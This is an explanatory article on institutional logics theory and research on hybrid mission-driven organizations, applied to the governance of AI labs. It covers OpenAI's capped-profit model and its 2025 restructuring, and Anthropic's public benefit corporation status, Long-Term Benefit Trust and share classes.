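# Competing institutional logics and the tension between mission and market at AI labs

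## What an institutional logic is

Institutional logics are the socially shared rules people in an organization use to judge which goals are legitimate and which reasons are good. Sociologists and management scholars have used the idea since the 1980s to explain why organizations under similar pressure behave differently, and why people inside one organization can disagree about what counts as a sensible decision. For example, whenever a company finishes training an advanced AI model, it can release the model immediately or hold it for two months of further safety tests. An investor and a safety researcher may know the same facts about the model and still judge the delay by different standards, without either being confused or dishonest. The theory tries to explain where those standards come from.

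An institutional logic is a socially constructed pattern of beliefs, rules and practices that defines what is rational and legitimate in one area of life. The definition includes practices because they can carry a logic whatever the participants believe. An earnings call, for example, carries the logic of the market, and peer review carries the logic of a profession. *Institutional Logics* (Thornton and Ocasio, 2008) quotes a shorter definition from Robert Jackall, a sociologist who studied corporate managers in the 1980s: a logic is "the way a particular social world works."

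### From five institutions to seven

In the 1970s and 1980s, institutional sociologists mostly studied why organizations in the same field grow alike, and concluded that organizations copy whatever forms their surroundings treat as proper. Roger Friedland and Robert Alford thought this explanation left out the content of institutions. They introduced the term "institutional logic" in 1985 and developed it in a 1991 chapter, which described Western society as a system of several large institutions: the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the nuclear family and Christian religion. Each has its own central logic. Where these logics contradict one another, people find both a reason to act differently and the resources to do so.

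That chapter was a sketch and gave little guidance on how to find a logic in real data. Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio provided some in *Institutional Logics and the Historical Contingency of Power in Organizations* (1999), which compared two logics within a single American industry. Thornton's *Markets from Culture* (2004) then set out a general scheme of six institutional orders, which are areas of society that each have their own logic. She added the profession and the corporation to the 1991 list and removed democracy, which she treated as an ideology that can appear in several orders. She also stopped calling the state "bureaucratic", since General Motors and the Catholic Church have bureaucracies too.

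Thornton, Ocasio and Michael Lounsbury added community as the seventh order in 2012, in the book that most later research cites. They argue for the addition in the third chapter, *Defining the Interinstitutional System*, partly from history. In the American insurance, dairy and grain industries of the late nineteenth century, ordinary joint-stock corporations competed with associations whose members promised to cover one another's losses, and neither the market nor the corporate order describes these associations well. They also borrow a definition of community that requires shared activities or beliefs and ties such as loyalty or common values, but not a shared territory, so it includes open-source programmers.

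*Institutional Logics Versus Norm Circles* (Modell, 2026) reports Alistair Mutch's view that community, the seventh order, depends too much on local context to count as an order of society, and that law is an order the scheme has missed. Both objections matter for AI labs. The network of people who worry about risks from AI is an obvious candidate for the community order, and much of the fighting over lab missions has gone through corporate law, which the scheme does not include as an order.

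### The grid, and the delayed model

The 2012 chapter lays out the orders as the seven columns of a grid. The nine rows are categories on which the orders differ, such as where legitimacy comes from and who holds authority. Thornton's 2004 version circulates most widely but has no community column, so the entries below follow the 2012 grid, lightly reworded and without family and religion.

| | Market | Corporation | Profession | State | Community |
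|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Share price | Market position of the firm | Personal expertise | Democratic participation | Unity of will; trust and reciprocity |
| Authority | Shareholder activism | Board of directors, top management | Professional association | Bureaucratic domination | Commitment to community values and ideology |
| Identity | Faceless | Bureaucratic roles | Quality of craft, personal reputation | Social and economic class | Emotional connection, ego-satisfaction and reputation |
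| Norms | Self-interest | Employment in the firm | Membership in guild or association | Citizenship in the nation | Group membership |
| Attention | Status in the market | Status in the hierarchy | Status in the profession | Status of interest group | Personal investment in the group |
| Strategy | More efficiency and profit | Greater size and diversification | Greater personal reputation | Greater community good | More status and honor for members and practices |

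Some cells are so terse that they are cryptic. "Faceless" presumably means that in a pure market it doesn't matter who the buyer or seller is. "Bureaucratic domination" is Max Weber's phrase for rule through offices and regulations.

The book does not discuss AI labs, so applying its grid to the delayed model is only an illustration. Someone reasoning purely by the market logic would ask what two months of lost sales would cost and how investors would price the delay. Someone reasoning by the corporate logic would ask who has the authority to sign off, and whether a late launch would weaken the firm's position or upset the plans of other divisions. Someone thinking as a professional would ask whether the tests meet the standard that competent colleagues would apply, and whether a respected researcher would put her name to the results. An official, or an employee thinking as a citizen, would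 ask who bears the risk and whether those people had any say. A member of a community would ask what the lab had promised to others who share its values, and how an early release would affect their trust.

The reasoning in either column can support releasing the model or waiting. A market reasoner can favor the tests because a model that fails in public loses customers, and a professional can oppose them because they are badly designed and will measure nothing. An outsider can therefore learn very little from the decision alone about which logic led to it, and this causes most of the difficulty in using the theory.

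### How a logic reaches a decision

To explain how a pattern in society at large gets into a particular meeting, Ocasio starts with the fact that executives cannot pay attention to everything. As Thornton and Ocasio summarize it, a logic ranks issues and solutions by importance and legitimacy, and it also gives decision makers an understanding of who they are and what their interests are. Together these determine which problems reach the agenda and which proposals count as solutions. At the imaginary lab, suppose the launch date is a standing item at the weekly meeting, while test results come up only when somebody raises them. The tests will then look like a scheduling problem, and the natural solution will be to shorten something, even if nobody argues against safety.

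Careers and loyalties also reinforce an institutional logic. People adopt the logic of groups they identify with, and they compete for status by their organization's rules for gaining it. The managers Jackall studied needed strong personal ties to their superiors to advance, and they kept that system going by playing along with it.

If logics shape what people want, it is not obvious how anyone could change one. The theory's answer is called embedded agency. People always act from within some logic, but most live within several, and the contradictions between them give people a choice. The 2012 chapter adds that the orders are "nearly decomposable", Herbert Simon's term for systems whose parts are connected loosely enough to separate, so a person can take an element from one order and use it in another. Friedland (2012), in his *Book review* of the volume, retells its case of James Cash Penney,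 a Baptist preacher's son who applied his idea of Christian fellowship to retail. His stores charged everyone the same price, set to earn a fair return instead of the highest possible one.

Recombination can also happen to people who did not seek it. When accounting firms took in management consultants, professional and market logics came into conflict in the same offices. Accountants who had once used a client's ledgers to check that the books were accurate began to use them to find consulting customers. The theory leaves open how freely people can choose and combine logics. The 2012 chapter says that strategic behavior is restrained and that the extent of that restraint "remains in question".

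### The publishing study

Thornton and Ocasio's 1999 article on American higher-education publishing from 1958 to 1990 remains the clearest demonstration that a change of logic can alter what happens in organizations. They used interviews and archives to describe two logics. Under the editorial logic, publishing was close to a profession, and publishers cared about relationships between authors and editors. Under the market logic that replaced it, publishers cared about competition for resources and growth by acquiring other firms. Thornton and Ocasio compared the two logics on nine points, including mission, authority and rules of succession, and checked their descriptions against publishers' own experience.

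They wanted to explain executive succession, the replacement of a firm's leader. They used event history models, which estimate how the chance of an event at a given time depends on a firm's circumstances, to test whether the same circumstances had the same effect in both periods. They found that succession depended on the organization's size and structure while the editorial logic prevailed, but on competition in the product market and the market for corporate control (the buying and selling of whole companies) once the market logic had taken over.

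Thornton and Ocasio report that competition for resources was greater in the editorial period but had more effect on decisions in the market period, when executives were paying attention to it. This is evidence against the explanation that publishers were simply responding to fiercer competition. In their 2015 essay *The Institutional Logics Perspective*, which has the same title as their book, Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury note that the number of acquisitions stayed the same across the two periods while their meaning and consequences changed. In *Personal Versus Market Logics of Control*, a companion study of the same industry and years, Thornton found that the risk of being acquired also had different causes in the two periods.

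A few publishers, however, never adopted the market logic, and the effects of founders and owners held in both periods. Thornton and Ocasio read the founder effect as a sign that individual leaders can persist with a logic that their surroundings have abandoned, which is relevant to an industry as young as AI. Their study also matches each logic to a period, so some other change over the same years could explain part of the difference, even with statistical controls for factors such as firm size and age. Lounsbury avoided this problem in a 2007 study of mutual funds by comparing places instead of periods. Boston funds followed a logic of trusteeship and aimed to preserve wealth, while New York funds pursued growth and performance, and the two groups responded differently to market forces.

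In the 2015 essay, Thornton and colleagues sorted the existing research by the orders involved and saw the market logic spreading through many fields into areas the professions once controlled, sometimes replacing the professional logic and sometimes blending with it. Finance and publishing fit this pattern, but other cases fit less well. In Alberta's health system, physicians and government settled into an uneasy balance, and academics in another study used their professional logic to resist corporate performance appraisal, at least partly with success. The pattern also comes from a literature review, and scholars tend to study industries where something dramatic has happened, so the review is better evidence that the shift is common than that it is general.

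### Finding a logic in the evidence

Researchers have broadly three methods for identifying which logic is at work in an organization. One is to compare the evidence with ideal types, which are deliberately pure descriptions of logics. The researcher writes down the types and then measures how close each organization comes to them, since real cases are always mixed. *What are Institutional Logics* (Berg Johansen and Waldorff, 2015) reviews such studies and describes how John Almandoz used this method to study the founding teams of local banks. He used two of the grid's categories, legitimacy and mission, to distinguish a financial logic from a community one.

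Counting words is another method. W. Richard Scott and colleagues tracked how often key terms from the professional and corporate orders appeared in American health-care publications over the years. Mary Ann Glynn and Lounsbury read newspaper reviews of a symphony orchestra before and after a strike, and found that critics wrote more about ticket sales and audience reactions afterwards. This method scales well, and others can check the results. Its weakness is that people choose their words for an audience. Architects in one study combined the vocabularies of business, profession and state to appeal to different kinds of client. A count of "safety" in an AI company's announcements would have the same weakness.

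The remaining method derives its categories from interviews and observation instead of setting them in advance. It gets closest to how people reason, but its results are hard to compare. Amy Binder's study of a housing organization, for example, produced logics labeled "bureaucracy", "children's welfare", "seeing the whole person" and "funding", and it is unclear how these relate to the logics in other studies. Thornton and Ocasio recommend combining qualitative and quantitative evidence, as the publishing study did.

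### Is everything a logic?

The most common objection concerns labels like Binder's. Berg Johansen and Waldorff found that some studies treat an order and a logic as the same thing, while others pair a full societal order with a logic the researcher coined, such as market with "aesthetic". Friedland, who helped start this line of research, wrote in 2012 that the "periodic table is getting increasingly crowded" and called for parsimony.

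Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer (2019) press the point further in *Uninhibited Institutionalisms*. They find it hard to say what the 2012 definition excludes, since it covers symbols and practices, individuals and organizations, and even the organizing of time and space. A more serious problem is that if behavior is already part of the logic, the logic can only rename the behavior, not explain it. This criticism seems right about much loose work, which uses the same interview quotations to identify a logic and to show its influence. It is less damaging to the publishing study, which described the logics from interviews and archives and then tested them against a separate record of who lost their jobs and when.

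Friedland's more basic objection is that the book leaves out value, the thing people in an institution are devoted to. He would tentatively replace share price, the grid's source of legitimacy for the market, with private property, and for the professions he would replace personal expertise with knowledge. Without such devotion, he argues, it is hard to explain why anyone follows a logic when no rule or sanction enforces it. He also doubts that logics can be separated into movable parts: "The more decomposable they are, the less they can be argued to exist." If he is right, Penney's shops are a rarer achievement than the book suggests.

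Defenders of the theory reply that critics mistake a tool for a description. *Defining the Interinstitutional System* warns that the contents of the cells will vary with the setting, and that nobody should use them as a fixed picture of society. It also requires claims built on the types to be falsifiable. Thornton and Ocasio had already answered the complaint that anything can count as a logic. In 2008 they argued that a mere strategy does not qualify, because a logic must also be a source of legitimacy and give people a sense of order.

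The reply is sound, but it describes how researchers ought to work, and many have not worked that way. Modell notes that researchers are tempted to take the seven orders as given and fit observations to them afterwards. Lounsbury and co-authors acknowledged in 2021 that much of the research had treated logics as ready-made types, and they called for closer study of how people enact and change them from day to day. The temptation is strong with AI companies, whose leaders talk fluently about markets, science, government and community, often in the same interview. If a lab holds its model back for two months, an analyst using the grid could attribute the delay to any of the five columns. To choose one, the analyst needs evidence that would not be expected under the others, such as what the lab did when it began losing customers because of the tests.

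## How organizations combine a mission with a business

A hybrid organization combines two or more logics at its core, usually a social mission and a business. Most research is about small ones, such as banks that lend to the poor and companies that employ people who struggle to find work elsewhere. Their managers regularly face versions of the delayed-model problem. A microlender, for instance, can make many tiny loans to poor villagers or fewer, larger loans to shopkeepers, which cost less to administer.

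### Four types of hybrid

People in some hybrids fight over such choices for years, while in others they barely notice them. Besharov and Smith (2014) explain the difference with two dimensions in *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*. Compatibility is the extent to which the logics imply consistent actions that reinforce one another. Centrality is the extent to which more than one logic is treated as valid and relevant to the organization's main work. It is low when one logic governs that work and the others are peripheral. The two dimensions give four types of organization, each with its own level of conflict.

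| Type | Compatibility | Centrality | Predicted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | Low | High | Extensive |
| Estranged | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Aligned | High | High | Minimal |
| Dominant | High | Low | None |

The framework predates today's AI labs, so placing one in it is a matter of interpretation. A lab that sells frontier models while warning that such models could be catastrophic looks contested. The warnings are part of its reason for existing, sales pay for nearly everything it does, and the two conflict when a competitor is about to launch and the lab's tests aren't finished. A defender of the lab could call it aligned, because revenue pays for safety research and customers prefer models that behave reliably. This is plausible for much of the daily work, such as stopping a model from inventing facts, but much less plausible for decisions about when to launch.

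Besharov and Smith trace an organization's position to conditions in its field, in the organization itself and among its members. These conditions suggest what would move a lab from one type to another. A law that made every competitor run the same tests would push a lab toward the aligned type, since it would no longer lose customers by taking time to test. Heavier dependence on investors would make the mission less central. The lab would then be of the estranged type as long as its safety staff kept objecting, and of the dominant type once they had left or had come to define safety as whatever customers would pay for. Aligned and dominant organizations both have little visible conflict, so an outsider who sees none can't tell whether a lab has reconciled its mission with its business or has stopped letting the mission interfere.

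### Separate units

The oldest way to manage competing logics is to give each its own unit, so that its followers rarely have to defend it to outsiders. Raynard (2016) argues in *Deconstructing complexity* that this works when each logic has recognized authority over its own territory, as law and accounting did for a long time. It works badly when people following different logics claim authority over the same decision. In neonatal intensive care, one of Raynard's examples, doctors, lawyers and parents can all claim a say at certain points in a child's treatment. By this reasoning, a lab's sales department and safety team could work separately for months, but both have a claim on the release date, so separation would only postpone their disagreement until that date had to be set.

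Separation can also leave one side with little influence. Gümüsay, Smets and Morris (2020), in *God at Work*, observe that the published cases of successful separation mostly come from organizations where one logic was already stronger and the weaker one stayed confined to its own part of the organization. A safety department can therefore protect a lab's mission or keep it from influencing the rest of the lab, and an organization chart doesn't show which is happening.

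In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (2015), Julie Battilana and three co-authors tested how a strong early social mission affects a business. They used data from 2003 to 2007 on French work-integration enterprises, which employ long-term unemployed people to prepare them for ordinary jobs. Founders' emphasis on the social mission directly improved an enterprise's social results, but enterprises with more of this emphasis were also less economically productive, which hurt their social results. Among the cases the researchers compared, the enterprises that managed this trade-off best gave social and commercial work to different groups and created "spaces of negotiation", where the groups had to work through their disagreements.

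Because of this trade-off, a mission-led organization that neglects its business can also harm its mission. But the trade-off applies awkwardly to AI. Higher productivity can allow a work-integration enterprise to help more people. It can also allow an AI lab to pay for more safety research, but the lab then builds more powerful models sooner, which adds to the danger that the research is supposed to reduce.

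### Choosing people and practices

Another approach is to hire people who are not already committed to either the mission or the business. Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian microfinance lenders, Banco Solidario and Caja Los Andes, in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). Banco Solidario hired people with experience in banking or in social work, and the two groups formed camps. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes "politically radical social workers" who had never expected to work in a bank. Los Andes mostly hired people without such experience and trained them to care about lending well, which gave them a common identity.

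Battilana and Dorado conclude that hiring and training are crucial early on but can reduce the tension only so far. They studied two lenders, which is too few to rule out other explanations. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) provides some wider support. It compares fourteen Peruvian and Bolivian microfinance nonprofits and identifies a shared culture as a main source of stability.

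An AI lab could hardly copy Los Andes, because it needs experienced researchers, and some of them come because they already hold strong views about the dangers of AI. Gümüsay and colleagues make the same point about religion, arguing that an employer can't realistically recruit people without convictions or train them to adopt new ones.

An organization can also mix practices instead of people. In *Inside the hybrid organization* (2013), Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos found that four French work-integration enterprises took some practices whole from the social-welfare logic and others whole from the commercial logic. They call this selective coupling. Researchers had expected hybrids either to compromise or to decouple, which means formally declaring one thing and doing another in daily work. Because the enterprises actually carried out these practices, they could satisfy outsiders without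 the effort of deception or negotiation.

The enterprises' choice of practices depended on their origins. In an earlier version of the study, Pache and Santos (2011) report that enterprises with roots in the social sector already had people's trust and borrowed freely from both social and commercial practices, while those with commercial roots had to prove themselves and adopted mostly social practices. Four cases can suggest this pattern but can't establish how common it is. If it holds for AI, a long list of safety practices may be a sign that a company needs acceptance, whatever its leaders believe.

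Selective coupling also does not resolve the hardest cases. A lab could publish risk reports to the standard of a scientific journal, pay its salespeople on commission like any software company, and be sincere about both. Neither practice would help it decide what to do when a contract is due and the risk report isn't finished.

### Guardrails and deliberate vagueness

Digital Divide Data, a nonprofit that began in Cambodia in 2001, sells data-entry services to employ and educate disadvantaged young people. Smith and Besharov (2017) studied its first ten years in *Bowing Before Dual Gods*, using 34 interviews, visits, board meetings and an archive of more than 3,000 documents. They attribute its survival partly to "guardrails" that kept its leaders from leaning too far toward either the social mission or the business. These included separate targets and accounts for each, leaders with expertise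 in each, and ties to outsiders who would complain if either suffered.

In the early years, managers hired people because they were disadvantaged and gave little weight to skill. Then, in October 2004, a new board member with a business background looked at the accounts and told his colleagues that they would run out of cash within three months. The leaders agreed that their primary goal was now to build a sustainable business that included opportunities for disadvantaged people, and they began looking for recruits who were both poor and able. By 2008, client revenue covered the operating costs. A planned review that year found that the organization had made little progress in spreading its model, and the board pushed for expansion to reach more people in need.

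Smith and Besharov think the guardrails worked because the leaders also believed the two missions conflicted but depended on each other. People who cared about only one of them did not stay. In 2005 the organization asked the general manager of its Phnom Penh office to resign because he kept putting efficiency ahead of staff development.

A critic in 2005 could reasonably have said that the business had taken over. The change looks like healthy adaptation mainly because the organization later shifted back, and nobody could have known that it would. The study has other limits, most of which Smith and Besharov state themselves. They chose an organization that had succeeded, one of them was a friend of the founder, and the founder was still in charge when they wrote. They leave open whether their model fits larger and older hybrids, where established procedures make it harder to change course.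 Because Digital Divide Data was a nonprofit, it had no shareholders who stood to gain from removing the guardrails.

Even with guardrails, an organization's leaders still have to set the balance between its logics. Management at KT Bank, the first Islamic bank in Germany, tried to set this balance and failed. Gümüsay and colleagues studied the bank's founding over 24 months, observing it for 60 days and conducting 73 interviews. Some employees wanted to rebuild banking on Islamic values, while others wanted to meet the religious rules and otherwise maximize profit. Managers proposed a ban on beards to make the bank look professional, but dropped it after it caused a heated dispute.

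The bank was deliberately vague about how religious it was. It chose a date tree for its logo, which religious employees could read as a symbol of Islam and others as a symbol of the environment. A draft mission statement had called it the first provider of "Islamic-compliant" finance in Germany, but the final version described an "ethical bank" that drew on both Islamic and universal values. Employees decided for themselves how much religion to bring to work, and few left. Some prayed at work, and religious conversations tended to happen in particular rooms and in Turkish or Arabic.

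Management wanted to give the bank's Ethics Council authority to approve what the bank offered, but German law reserves final authority for the board of directors, so the council became advisory. Senior managers said they would follow its advice anyway, because a public finding that the bank had broken religious rules would have been catastrophic. An advisory body can evidently have real power, provided customers and employees would react strongly if managers ignored it.

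Vagueness is attractive for an AI lab whose employees disagree about how dangerous their work is, and "beneficial AI" could serve the same purpose as "ethical bank". But while employees can each decide whether to pray, releasing a model is a collective decision, and KT Bank had trouble with those. It often postponed them, and when managers couldn't agree how Islamic a proposed credit card should be, they considered a version that left the question to customers. Vagueness helped the bank reach its opening in July 2015, but the fieldwork ended then, so the study can't show whether vagueness would still help in a bad year.

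### Mission drift and the Compartamos listing

Mission drift occurs when an organization gradually gives up its social purpose for another goal, usually revenue. In *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), Alnoor Ebrahim, Battilana and Johanna Mair explain it partly as a problem of accountability. Investors and customers can take their money elsewhere, but the people a mission is meant to help often can't apply that kind of pressure. Social results are also harder to measure than profits. Much therefore depends on the board, which has to monitor both social and financial performance and notice when one is crowding out the other.

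How an organization drifts from its mission depends on whether its customers are the people it aims to help. A microlender lends to the people it exists to help, so it drifts by charging them more or by seeking richer customers. Other organizations sell to one group in order to help another, and they drift by giving the commercial side most of the money and attention. An AI lab whose mission is to benefit humanity is closer to the second kind, because people who never use its models bear some of the risk and can't put pressure on the lab by cancelling a subscription.

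The best-known dispute over mission drift concerns Compartamos, a Mexican microlender that began as a nonprofit in 1990 and moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000. In April 2007 its shareholders sold about 30 percent of the company on the stock market for roughly $450 million. Its borrowers, mostly poor women, were paying close to 100 percent a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, who had recently won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, accused the company of behaving like the moneylenders that microcredit was supposed to replace. Defenders replied that high profits had paid for its growth to more than 600,000 borrowers and that the sale would draw private capital into lending to the poor.

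Richard Rosenberg analyzed the sale in 2007 for CGAP, a microfinance policy center based at the World Bank. He noted that institutions with a social mission, including the founding nonprofit and the American charity Accion, had held about two thirds of the shares beforehand. The high interest rates at Compartamos therefore came from owners committed to the mission, not from the stock market. These owners accepted the rates because the profits paid for faster growth, and growth meant reaching more poor people. The listing drew so much attention because it made some private shareholders rich.

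The Compartamos share sale suggests that leaving control of an AI lab with mission-minded owners may not prevent drift if they come to see growth as the mission. They could reason this way if they believe the world is safer when their lab leads the field. But the proceeds of the Compartamos sale went to the selling shareholders rather than the company, whereas a lab would sell new shares to pay for computing power. It may need to do so again, and would therefore have to keep investors willing to buy.

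### Whether hybrids last

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. Battilana, Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the crisis was no reason to give up on hybrids. Their research found that effective boards have members with experience of the mission and members with experience of the business, and at least one leader who works to connect them. A mixed board without such a leader often splits into factions. Their main example is IDEES, a French temporary-work enterprise whose structure they liken to OpenAI's. Its chair, Pierre Choux, met members between meetings and explained each group's views to the other, and the board regularly had dinner together.

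This is sensible advice for a board whose members misunderstand or distrust one another. It is less useful to a board that understands the disagreement but can't enforce its decision because employees or investors can reverse it.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. Raynard reads the earlier literature as showing that hybrids are "inherently problematical and difficult to sustain", because they only partly satisfy each outside audience while groups inside compete to impose their own beliefs. Pache herself co-wrote *Making Hybrids Work* (2015), which calls social enterprises fragile. The most troubling evidence is in *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations*, a study of a microfinance organization that failed after adapting in ways similar to successful hybrids. Most research on coping strategies covers organizations that survived, so it can't show how often the same strategies fail.

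In *Organizational Settlements*, Schildt and Perkmann (2017) question whether hybrids are unusual. They argue that all organizations routinely follow several logics, and that trouble comes in episodes, when an organization embraces a newly important one. If they are right, asking whether hybrids in general are stable makes little sense. A lab's prospects would depend on whether it had time to settle one conflict before the next began, and AI labs have so far had very little time.

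The evidence from small social enterprises probably applies best to AI labs where it concerns how people behave. Specialists can form camps, and vague language can hold a coalition together, in a company of any size. The effect of having more logics is less clear. *The U-shaped effect of logic multiplicity on organizational performance* (Capo, 2025) notes that most studies cover organizations with only two logics, whereas a lab has to deal with investors, scientists, governments and a community worried about AI risk. In an earlier version of that study, which used data on 336 California hospitals, performance fell as the number of logics rose and then recovered as it rose further. Hospitals, unlike small social enterprises, are large and complicated, but good performance doesn't prove that a mission has survived.

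The remedies transfer less well to AI labs, mainly because of money. Digital Divide Data covered its operating costs from sales and won grants of $1 million each from two foundations that shared its aims. Few foundations, if any, could pay for a frontier lab's computing, so the lab has to satisfy investors who expect a return. Digital Divide Data could also try new practices cheaply and abandon them, which is much harder after spending billions on a data center. Its board could count the people it had moved into better jobs. A lab's board can see how much revenue a two-month delay loses, but it has no comparable figure for the accidents the delay prevented.

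## The legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to raise money without giving investors control. Each has written its mission into legal documents and given people other than ordinary shareholders the power to choose most or all of its directors. Whether this protects the mission depends on who can enforce the documents and whether those people would do so when it costs money.

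### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that.

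OpenAI capped the first round of investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $1 billion could receive up to $100 billion, so if the stake returned $150 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $50 billion. The cap therefore had no effect at ordinary levels of commercial success. It was meant for a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the work people do, made OpenAI extraordinarily valuable. Until then, OpenAI's investors had the same financial reasons as any other company's investors to oppose, for example, a two-month delay for safety tests.

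In its announcement, OpenAI limited the multiple of 100 to first-round investors and said that it negotiated caps with each investor and expected them to be lower in later rounds. Many accounts nevertheless apply the multiple to all investors, including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so Microsoft's multiple was probably different. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence, quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. At a multiple of eight, for example, $1 billion could return at most $8 billion, a limit that a successful technology company might well reach.

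The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year starting in 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years. In the long run, it would limit only investors whose returns grew by more than 20 percent a year.

The rules about control mattered more from day to day. All investors and employees signed an agreement putting the partnership's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their financial interests. OpenAI put this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, investors had no say. But Altman's return in 2023 showed that the documents gave directors no way to keep the company running if staff and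 investors refused to cooperate.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who wanted the cap on their returns removed. Their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned itself into a more conventional company with uncapped shares. Investors who take large risks count on a few enormous gains to cover many losses, and a cap removes those gains.

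OpenAI also planned at first to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. It reached an agreement with them in October 2025, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, while the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation also kept the power to appoint every member of the company's board. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

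Suppose, as a simplification, that investors and employees could have taken $300 billion in total before reaching their caps. If OpenAI returned $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, but a 26 percent stake would bring it $78 billion. If OpenAI returned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion under the old arrangement but only $260 billion under the new one. In this example, the new arrangement leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI returns less than about $405 billion and worse off if it returns more.

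OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended the restructuring partly by arguing that the nonprofit remained in control and would have major resources before AGI arrived. This defense is reasonable if the nonprofit's main job is to give money away, but weaker if the cap was supposed to ensure that the public, not a few shareholders, would own most of the wealth from AGI.

Ebrahim, who co-wrote the 2014 account of mission drift, criticizes the result in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. He contrasts it with Health Net, a California nonprofit health insurer. When Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80 percent of its equity to a foundation. He also argues that OpenAI's nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This seems overstated, because the Foundation's 26 percent stake determines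 its share of the profits, and its control comes from appointing the directors.

Ebrahim's other objection, that the two boards overlap, is harder to answer. The agreement lets a safety and security committee of the Foundation's board require "mitigation measures", which could include stopping a release. It also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not financial issues, when they decide questions of safety and security. These rules are unusually clear about the delayed model. The committee can hold it back, and the company's directors may not weigh lost sales against the danger. But when Ebrahim wrote in February 2026, all but one of the directors sat on both boards. The Foundation's directors were therefore supervising themselves, and to replace the company's board they would have had to dismiss almost all of their own members from it. The exception was Zico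 Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and his position gives the committee some independence.

Outside OpenAI's board, enforcement falls mainly to the two attorneys general. They can sue OpenAI, which few others can do on behalf of a charity's mission. They can also agree to change the terms. One scholar told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for such a change.

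Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024 to enforce its original charitable mission, which he said it had abandoned. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

### The duty to balance

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term.

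The main effect of being a public benefit corporation (PBC) is to let directors refuse money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to stockholders, because the price was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

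The duty gives directors wide discretion. Delaware's statute protects their balancing decisions if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that some person of sound judgment would approve. Delaying a model's release by two months for testing would easily meet this standard, and so would releasing it immediately. Courts have little reason to second-guess either decision, because the statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest.

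Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that investors expected for Anthropic, 2 percent would cost $30 billion, so listing the company made the duty much easier to enforce for people with $2 million to invest. People harmed by an AI system cannot sue to enforce the duty unless they own enough shares. Stockholders who think the board has given up too much profit can also sue, and they may be more eager to do so.

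Directors also have wide freedom in measuring the public benefit. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei, its president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. The report may well be useful to outsiders, but the company chose the headings and made the assessment. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

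### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders normally elect a PBC's directors, so they can replace a board that puts the mission first. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to reduce this risk. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust supplements the PBC form through a special class of shares. Accounts from that time describe a board of five. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

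Anthropic divided its stock into five classes before it went public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these classes in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
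| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including three directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |

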